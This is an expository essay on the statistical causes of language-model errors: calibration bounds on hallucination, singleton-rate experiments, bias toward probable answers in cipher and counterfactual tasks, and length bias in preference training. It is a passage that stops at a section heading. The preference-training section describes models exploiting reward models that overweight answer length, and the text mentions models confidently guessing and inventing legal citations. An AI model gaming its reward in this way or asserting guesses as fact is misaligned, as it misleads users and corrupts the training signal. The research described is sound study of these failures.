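A language model trained only on true text would still make false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Ordinary text contains many such sentences, so a model that predicts text well must give some probability to sentences of this kind, including ones it has never seen. This is useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the model writes one of these sentences that it hasn't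 seen, it will almost certainly be false.

Kalai and Vempala call these facts arbitrary because no rule determines them. They distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, which a model can infer after learning how numbers work. Their argument is about arbitrary facts that are missing from the training text.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such facts are missing. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one statement at random then has a 20% chance of removing a birthday from the text entirely. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source should therefore give birthdays that the text doesn't contain. Kalai and colleagues call a fact that appears exactly once a singleton, and the singleton rate is the share of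 training statements that are singletons.

If about 20% of future birthday statements will be new, a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. Its training text doesn't show which of these are true, and every person has 364 wrong dates, so almost all of that probability goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration, with small corrections for the size of the training text and the number of true facts relative to possible falsehoods. The result holds for any training method or architecture.

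Calibration here applies to whole statements. Kalai and Vempala point out that older models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated on individual words but produced mostly gibberish. To check calibration for statements, they group all the statements a model gives the same probability and compare the group's total probability with its share of real text. A model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability for an unfamiliar person can pass this check, even though it has learned nothing about that person's birthday.

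### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors of all kinds by comparing writing with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from error-free training text, and the other half are picked at random from a set of plausible errors. For example, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting the rest.

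The model's error rate as a writer is then related to its error rate as a sorter:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of true text that those statements make up.

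The proof considers two mistakes in sorting statements, accepting an error and rejecting true text. The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts is smaller than their total probability. The share of true text it rejects is within δ of the total probability it gives to everything it rejects. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, since there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors make up the rest. The two shares add up to 2 · err_iiv, and the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors add up to err.

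When the model answers questions, the counts apply to each question separately. Consider people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. The best a calibrated model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It classifies all the errors correctly but also rejects all the true dates, so err_iiv is one half. Each question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". With δ equal to zero, the bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. If such people account for 20% of the questions and the model gets all the others right, the bound is 19.5% and the actual rate is 19.9%.

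The same inequality covers errors not caused by missing facts. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so sorting is easy and the bound is low. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" if the pronoun came earlier in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model must be wrong at least half of the time on an even mix of the two cases. The limited context causes this error, so more training on the same objective would not remove it.

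### Why training keeps miscalibration small

The bound only matters if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training should make it small, because if δ were large, the loss would be easy to lower. Suppose the statements a model accepts make up 80% of the true text, but the model gives them 90% of its probability, so that δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of those statements by 4/9, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one, would bring the accepted statements' total down to 80% and lower the average loss per statement by about 0.04.

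More generally, suppose we multiply the accepted probabilities by a number s. At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Like Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about short answers, this argument assumes that training finds such easy improvements.

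A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues need only this form of calibration for their bound, so the bound would still apply to a base model that was poorly calibrated in other ways.

The birthday example also shows why next-word prediction discourages abstention. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" about the 20% of people whose birthdays it has not learned. If the true text always gives a date, the model's accepted answers have all of its probability but make up only 80% of the text. This makes δ 0.2, which removes the lower bound on errors. But abstaining raises the model's loss. When the text gives an unfamiliar person's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has a loss of 5.9, while one that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the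 dates has a loss of 10.5.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this research, argues that adding abstentions to the training text would not remove the errors either. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact. An obituary writer, for example, knows the date of birth and states it, even if a model could not have learned it from other text. A model that abstains as often as people do would still guess in many cases where it has no information.

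Some of the evidence that base models are calibrated comes from two plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4. They compare the probabilities the model gave to the options in a multiple-choice exam with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala read this as consistent with their theory, under which reducing hallucinations should make a model less calibrated, but they note that choosing from four options is different from generating statements. The plots are only indirect support because they don't measure hallucination or isolate the effect of the objective.

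### The birthday bound in numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derived a more precise version of the singleton bound. With at least 99% probability, any training method gives

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, |E| is 364. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%. With one million examples, the lower bound is about 0.08 before subtracting δ. With 100 million, it is about 0.18. With 100,000, the correction for sample size is larger than 0.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The often-repeated summary that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% hallucinations is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

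A matching result shows that the bound can't be much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 0.21 with one million examples and 0.20 with 100 million. Larger training sets do not lower the error rate in this example because the singleton rate stays at 20%. The error rate would fall if the additional text repeated facts that had been singletons.

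The singleton rate is a share of training statements rather than of people. Suppose 1,000 statements mention 200 people once each and 50 people 16 times each. Then 80% of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The predicted error rate assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Someone who mostly asks about obscure people should expect more errors than the bound suggests.

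### Experiments on singletons

Nobody can count every fact in the training text of a large commercial model, so researchers have tested the theory on smaller datasets they control. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the previous item. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some records more than others. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

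The direction of the effect fits the theory, but the size of the increase is harder to interpret. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, which lowered the bound. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship varied with the type of model and the data, so they treated the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect. These simple models can also join the start of one record to the end of another, which becomes more likely when the data contain more distinct records. Removing singletons from a dataset of fixed size tends to reduce the number of distinct records, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of that number from the effect of the singleton rate.

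They then tried to lower hallucination by making models less calibrated. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies using the usual next-word loss. In one test, about 28% of the training biographies were singletons. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each. For T5-Small, a model with separate parts for reading and writing, hallucination fell by roughly 40% while miscalibration rose. When asked directly for facts, the model was about as accurate as before. Without the repetition, it would have kept getting slightly more accurate but hallucinated more.

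Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by making the model overconfident about some of the true facts, so it generates those facts more often and makes fewer guesses about the others. Such a model could bring up the repeated facts too often.

Repetition had different effects in GPT-2, which generates text with a single network, as most current chatbots do. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination. Repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%, whereas early repetition had little effect on the T5 models. The theory can't explain this difference, because it gives only a minimum error rate. Greater miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the model may still make as many errors or more. Whether it makes fewer errors depends on which statements gain probability, and the architecture affects that.

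A later experiment used scientific data, where some of a model's guesses may turn out to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They called a set of chemical elements a singleton if it appeared in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, belong to the same set because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen.

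As the singleton rate rose, the models correctly proposed more materials that had entered a public database after their training data ended. In a separate test on materials from the same period as the training data, one of the models produced more correct new formulas and more hallucinations. The test accepted only the recorded formula, so some answers counted as wrong might have been valid materials. When Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of different element sets fixed at 5,000, they still found more discoveries at higher singleton rates, so variety alone cannot explain the discoveries. They did not report hallucinations in that comparison.

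After training on the same examples three or five times, discoveries no longer changed much with the singleton rate, but miscalibration now rose with it. The loss formula and the set of facts were the same, so the number of passes through the data had changed the outcome. Both studies suggest that the singleton rate and the training schedule strongly influence how often a model generates false statements, even when the objective is always next-word prediction.

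### Facts that are not arbitrary

The singleton bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues object that this leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. In science, known patterns make some unseen statements more plausible than others. If a plausible guess has a probability γ of being true, a model should produce γ/(1 − γ) true guesses for every false one. When γ is one half, it produces one true guess for every false one. For a birthday, γ is 1/365, so it produces 364 false guesses for every true one. The singleton rate still affects how often a model makes unsupported statements, but the share of these that are false depends on the subject.

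Many everyday facts probably lie between these cases. A person's name, for example, gives some information about their nationality but almost none about their birthday. Kalai and Vempala apply their bound only to facts for which the training text gives no useful clues, so an error rate calculated for birthdays shouldn't be applied to factual questions in general.

The bound also doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Models have often invented academic references, and lawyers have submitted court documents that cited nonexistent cases. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in several places, such as databases and the author's own website. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, so calibration shouldn't require a model to make them up. They suggest that the model may not have enough capacity to store all the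 titles. If so, these errors occur because the model doesn't fit the training text closely enough, and reducing the loss further should help.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the theory's definition of a fact, which counts a statement as true if the source of the training text could have produced it and false otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even if it were correct. They keep this definition and ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They find that a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, even if it is miscalibrated, and that a larger training set alone will not prevent this. Making a model less calibrated therefore helps only if it also makes the model produce fewer statements outside that data.

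### Word order and abstention

These arguments do not depend on predicting words from left to right. Kalai and Vempala note that fitting whole documents and fitting the next word are the same statistical objective. Real networks depend on the order of the text, as the reversal curse shows, but the singleton bound applies even to models without this limitation. A calibrated masked diffusion model would still have to guess an unfamiliar person's birthday about as often as an ordinary language model.

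The pressure to guess comes from training a model to match the distribution of text. Other methods do this too, so the pressure isn't specific to next-word prediction. The objective leads a calibrated model to assign probability to facts it hasn't learned, and the training text determines how much.

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. Post-training can move a model towards abstaining, and some post-trained models contain circuits that respond differently to known and unknown names.

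Even so, post-trained models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The singleton bound can account for guessing in the base model, but it can't explain why guessing persists after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

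## Wrong answers pulled towards common text, from 2023

Language models have also often failed at questions that contain everything needed to answer them, such as decoding a simple cipher or counting the words in a list. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted from the training objective that models would make more mistakes when the right answer is unusual text, or when the task rarely appears in writing, even if neither makes the task harder. The 2023 paper tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the version published in 2024 added three more models.

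### The teleological approach

McCoy and colleagues infer a system's likely errors from the problem it was trained to solve. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for goal. Biologists similarly trace a bird's good spatial memory to its habit of burying seeds. McCoy and colleagues took the idea from cognitive science, where David Marr argued in 1982 for a computational level of analysis, which describes the problem a system solves rather than the steps it uses. In 1990, John Anderson described the problem in terms of the system's goal, environment and computational limits. For a language model, these are the training task, the text and the architecture.

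Starting from the training objective changes which tests a researcher thinks to run. Someone testing whether a model can decode ciphers might try several ciphers and messages of different lengths. They would have no reason to vary how ordinary the decoded message sounds, because the decoding procedure is the same for any message. A researcher who starts from the fact that the model was trained to predict text would make this one of the first things to vary.

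### Deriving the predictions

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

McCoy and colleagues describe the model's job as finding the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

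The likelihood, P(input | output), is the probability of the coded message if a candidate output is the true message. The prior, P(output), is the candidate's probability as a piece of text, ignoring the coded message. A perfect decoder would give the true message a likelihood of 1 and every other message 0, so the prior would make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect, and if it gives a wrong message a likelihood above 0, the prior can determine whether the network outputs that message or the true one.

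Suppose a model gives the true message a likelihood of 0.9 and a single rival a likelihood of 0.1, but the rival is 20 times more probable as text. The odds are 0.9 × 1 to 0.1 × 20, so the true message has a probability of 31%. A system that always picks the most probable message would get this one wrong. It would get it right only if the true message's likelihood were more than 20 times the rival's.

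A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so its likelihoods for that task should be less accurate. The table extends the invented example to a rare task with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives the resulting probability of the true message.

| Prior probability of the true message | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times the rival's | 99% | 97% |
| One twentieth of the rival's | 31% | 7% |

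In this example, the rarity of the task matters much more when the right answer is improbable. If the model can barely do the task, all the likelihoods are similar and the prior determines the answer, so the output should be a very common piece of text. GPT-4 once decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the input to matter less than the probability of the output. A model can usually apply what it has learned to a new input, so an unfamiliar input should cause errors only when the task requires experience with that particular input. The probability of the output should matter whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer. They claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates a likelihood and a prior, not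 that the model does so itself.

### Improbable answers

The 2024 version tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, which newer models have since replaced. The eleven tasks included decoding ciphers, reversing a list of words, forming acronyms, counting, sorting and arithmetic. A short computer program could do most of these tasks equally well with any words. The models always chose the most probable word, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

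To vary the probability of the answers, McCoy and colleagues began with sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled most of the words to make a third, even less probable version. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in the most and least favourable conditions. In two of the results, something other than the answer's probability varied.

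| Task | What varied | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

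The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect on all five tasks in this comparison, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 never decoded a cipher correctly, and Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well in all conditions.

The errors also moved towards common text. In one test, McCoy and colleagues replaced a single word of an ordinary sentence with an unlikely one and encoded the result in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded names that "were chanted for security reasons" as names that "were changed". This example is weak evidence by itself, because rot-13 turns t into g, so a model that left the g undecoded would also have written "changed". But across the test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

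Counting showed a similar pattern. Models were often most accurate when the right answer was a multiple of ten, which people write more often than other numbers. When given 29 letters to count, GPT-4 answered 30. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy was more closely related to how often a number appears in text than to its size. Accuracy rose again at each round number instead of falling steadily as lists got longer, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

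### Rare tasks

McCoy and colleagues found that the most common shift ciphers in a large collection of web text use shifts of 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and forums use 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other. Claude 3 did well on some rarer shifts, which suggests that it had a more general method, though its accuracy also peaked at 13.

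The main comparison was between rot-13 and rot-12, which is no more complicated but over 100 times rarer online. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded rot-13 significantly better. However, a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets rot-13 right, because moving 13 places either way in a 26-letter alphabet leads to the same letter. GPT-4's success with a shift of 3 and failure with a shift of 2 are harder to explain without the difference in frequency.

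Pig Latin, a children's code based on English, allows a finer comparison. It moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Writers differ on words that begin with a vowel, so "and" may become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 mentions of these variants in a public collection of training text, and invented a fifth, "andsay", that never appeared there. When the models translated English into Pig Latin, they were generally more accurate with the more common variants, and the differences between variants were significant for four of the five models. When they translated back into English, the differences were significant for only two, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

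Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order is about 150 times rarer online than sorting them alphabetically, and all five models did worse at it. GPT-4 correctly applied (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, to the number 328. For the same number, it applied (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use, and gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks, as predicted. The main exception was a test that asked for the birthdays of public figures, which a model can know only from its training text. All five models did much better with more probable names. This agrees with the argument about facts that appear only once, although the test measured the probability of the name, not how often the training text gave the birthday.

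### Familiar tasks with different rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, reached similar conclusions using eleven other tasks. They changed one assumption of each familiar task but kept the general method the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. A model that had learned a general method of addition should have been able to use it in either base.

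A model might fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers also gave it a simpler question that depended on the same rule. For addition, they asked for the whole number after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition, with and without a request to think step by step, and on the simpler question.

| Base | Addition, direct answer | Addition, step by step | Next number |
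|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 usually identified which base it should use, but still added badly in bases other than 10. It did worse in bases 9 and 11, the closest to 10, than in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in computing. Its accuracy therefore depended more on how familiar a base is than on how close it is to 10.

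The same thing happened in chess and programming. When the researchers swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 88% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. It also struggled to predict the output of programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the first item in a list as 1 instead of 0.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks may be harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%, so it did have some ability to add in other bases. The researchers also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones, which suggests that they had learned some general methods alongside habits specific to the usual rules.

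Familiarity does not explain every result. In one task, models had to give the positions of objects on a map. When the researchers rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy on direct answers fell from 79% to 6%, while the accuracy of PaLM-2, a Google model, rose from 90% to 93%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from different training text, but this is hard to test because nobody outside the companies can inspect that text.

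McCoy and colleagues regard these findings as a special case of their own. Their account also applies to tasks with no standard version, such as multiplying by an arbitrary fraction. For several tasks, they counted how often each version appears in public text, whereas Wu and colleagues inferred which conditions were common.

### Working step by step

If models fail because they answer too quickly, chain-of-thought prompting, which has them write out the steps, should help. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on shift ciphers, using seven-letter strings that ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it decoded one letter at a time before giving the whole word.

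The model did almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. If it had followed the decoding rule exactly, it should have scored close to 100% on the letters too.

The researchers found that GPT-4 was more accurate on common words than on nonsense, and on the popular shift of 13 than on similar shifts. Accuracy also fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25. This suggests that GPT-4 was stepping through the alphabet in whichever direction was shorter, with some chance of error at each step. A shift of 25, for example, requires only one step forwards. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

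GPT-4 wrote down each letter it decoded, so the researchers could compare the letters with its final word. For example, it might decode S, T, A and Z but still answer "STAY". The table gives their total results for 100 words in each group.

| Shift | Right answer | Every letter right | Final word right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common word | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21% | 8% |
| 13 | Common word | 16% | 70% |
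| 13 | Nonsense | 16% | 26% |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded all the letters correctly equally often for common words and nonsense, but its final answer was right 70% of the time for common words and 26% for nonsense. The difference arose when it turned the letters into a word. This is nearly a direct observation of the effect the Bayesian argument predicts, since the evidence was about the same in both cases but the prior differed. The preference for common text corrected many mistakes when the answer was an ordinary word, but when the answer was nonsense, it sometimes led GPT-4 to turn correctly decoded letters into a wrong answer.

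The higher scores for a shift of 13 suggest that GPT-4 had also memorised a way to get from the coded word to the answer, which could make up for wrong letters. The written letters still mattered, because when Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each one, it was about as accurate as when it answered directly.

A similar mistake appears in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), which used shift ciphers to test GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, the model answered "ranker zlmqwe". The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", so it decoded the second nonsense word correctly but turned the first into an English word. With a shift of 12, GPT-4o decoded at most 36% of messages exactly.

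### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The model wrote a long chain of thought before answering. Users could not read this chain, but OpenAI reported its length in tokens. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran some of their earlier experiments, this time on o1.

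The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance on all four tasks used to test it. For shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. In most cases it was more accurate than earlier models, especially when swapping articles.

The frequency of the task had a smaller effect. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did about equally well on both versions. Its scores were so high that the tests might have been too easy to reveal a difference, so the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the decoded message was improbable, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but it did about equally well with both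 when the message was probable. In the invented example above, the rarity of the task also matters most when the right answer is improbable.

When forming acronyms, o1 was right 100% of the time using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, but its chain of thought used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for the rarer cipher. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens for the common and rare versions.

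McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with the teleological approach, since o1 was trained on reasoning problems and probably also extensively on next-word prediction. But this is a weak test, because the reasoning training could also have explained the result if the preference for common text had disappeared. A stronger test would require predicting how much of the preference should remain after a given amount of reasoning training, and OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training for outsiders to do this.

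There appears to be no published replication of these experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how much of the effect found in GPT-4 (2023) and o1 (2024) remains in current models. In the closest recent work, *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. All six were far from perfect, and they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These questions are much more open-ended than a cipher, so a model can fail for many reasons unrelated to how common the right answer is.

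### How much next-word prediction explains

The experiments compare easy and hard cases for the same model. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that any of the tasks is impossible for language models, so a later model that decodes every cipher would not refute them, though it would make the effect less important in practice. Better prompts and larger models raised accuracy in their tests, but the same patterns remained wherever there were still enough errors to measure.

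The results do not show whether next-word prediction in particular causes the patterns or whether other ways of learning the statistics of text would also produce them, because no experiment here compared models trained on the same text with different objectives. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that other models of text would probably favour probable answers too, and they expect almost any system that learns statistically to do better on tasks it has seen more often.

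The models in the main study had also gone through post-training. McCoy and colleagues left it out of their analysis because next-word prediction takes up most of training and, they conjecture, shapes the model more. They tried two smaller public model families, OLMo and Llama 2, but these scored 0% on most tasks, too low to show any trend.

People show some of the same effects. They tend to do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one, and they read probable sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less affected because they can apply an explicit rule, but did not test any people on the tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had little time, and better with enough time to check their work.

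A model that can run computer code may avoid the problem. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 could do much better on their tasks when it ran code, though they did not test this systematically. A program that shifts letters by 12 places is as reliable as one that shifts them by 13, and it works on nonsense as well as on ordinary sentences. The model still has to write the program by predicting text, but short programs for shift ciphers are common in text.

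## Long answers from preference training, from 2023

Chatbots often write much more than a question needs, and their answers tend to get longer during preference training. A model trained to match existing text should instead write answers about as long as the ones in that text. The usual explanation for the extra length is length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. The people who compare answers favour length only slightly, so the explanation must also account for how strong the tendency becomes in the model.

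### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose raters compare two equally good answers and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of these odds. A reward model that fits the choices exactly therefore scores the longer answer ln 1.5, or about 0.405, higher.

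With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.405/β). The table shows how often a fully trained model would write the longer of the two answers, given how often it did so before training.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 75% |

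With β = 1, a model that starts out writing the longer answer 50% of the time ends up choosing it as often as the raters did. With β = 0.1, it writes the longer answer almost every time, although the raters chose the shorter one 40% of the time. Training maximises the average reward, so if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, a slightly higher reward for longer answers is enough to make the model write them almost every time.

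Small leads in reward also add up. Suppose raters choose a medium answer over a short one 60% of the time, and a long answer over the medium one equally often. The long answer then leads the short one by 0.81 in reward, and with β = 0.1 the odds of the model giving the long answer rather than the short one rise by a factor of more than 3,000. Real training may stop well before it reaches this solution.

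### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on a technical question site. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being instructed to be unhelpful. For each set, the researchers fitted a reward model and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama.

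| Preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

To get the last column, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored hardly any better after training. But few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, so this comparison relied on little data. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which left less to gain from writing more.

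Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, where an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 scores 1. Language models, used in place of human judges, compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. Models trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the learned rewards.

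These judges probably favored longer answers too, but that doesn't explain the whole result. The researchers also drew eight answers from the starting model for each question and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, the trained model averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages padding by repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by adding description. Rewarding length can therefore change other features of the answers, and the experiment does not show that the improvement wasn't real.

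### Attempts to stop the lengthening

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to reinforcement learning, which should have solved the problem if reinforcement learning caused it. They tripled the weight of the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and discarded long answers during training. Some of these changes worked fairly well, cutting the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. But answers were always longer than before training, and the reward was always lower than with the standard method. In several cases, penalising length or discarding long answers stopped the reward from rising at all, as one would expect if the model had few other ways to raise it.

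The reward models were the main source of the extra length. The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but among answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. The researchers found that the reward model had learned almost nothing from most of the training examples. When it confidently favored one answer in a pair, that answer was usually the longer one, including in pairs where it favored the wrong answer. Length is often easier to detect than the qualities that distinguish a good answer, so a reward model can rely on length more than the raters did.

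Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than those of the starting model, and the judges preferred them to the standard method's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length but left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting the raters' choices. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so imbalanced data can't have been its only cause there.

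A drop in accuracy after a correction for length doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model judges quality any worse. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of their test pairs, so a model can score 58% just by picking the longer answer and may lose accuracy when it stops doing so. They also found that rewards rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A penalty that subtracts the same amount for every token can't match this curve.

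### Direct Preference Optimization

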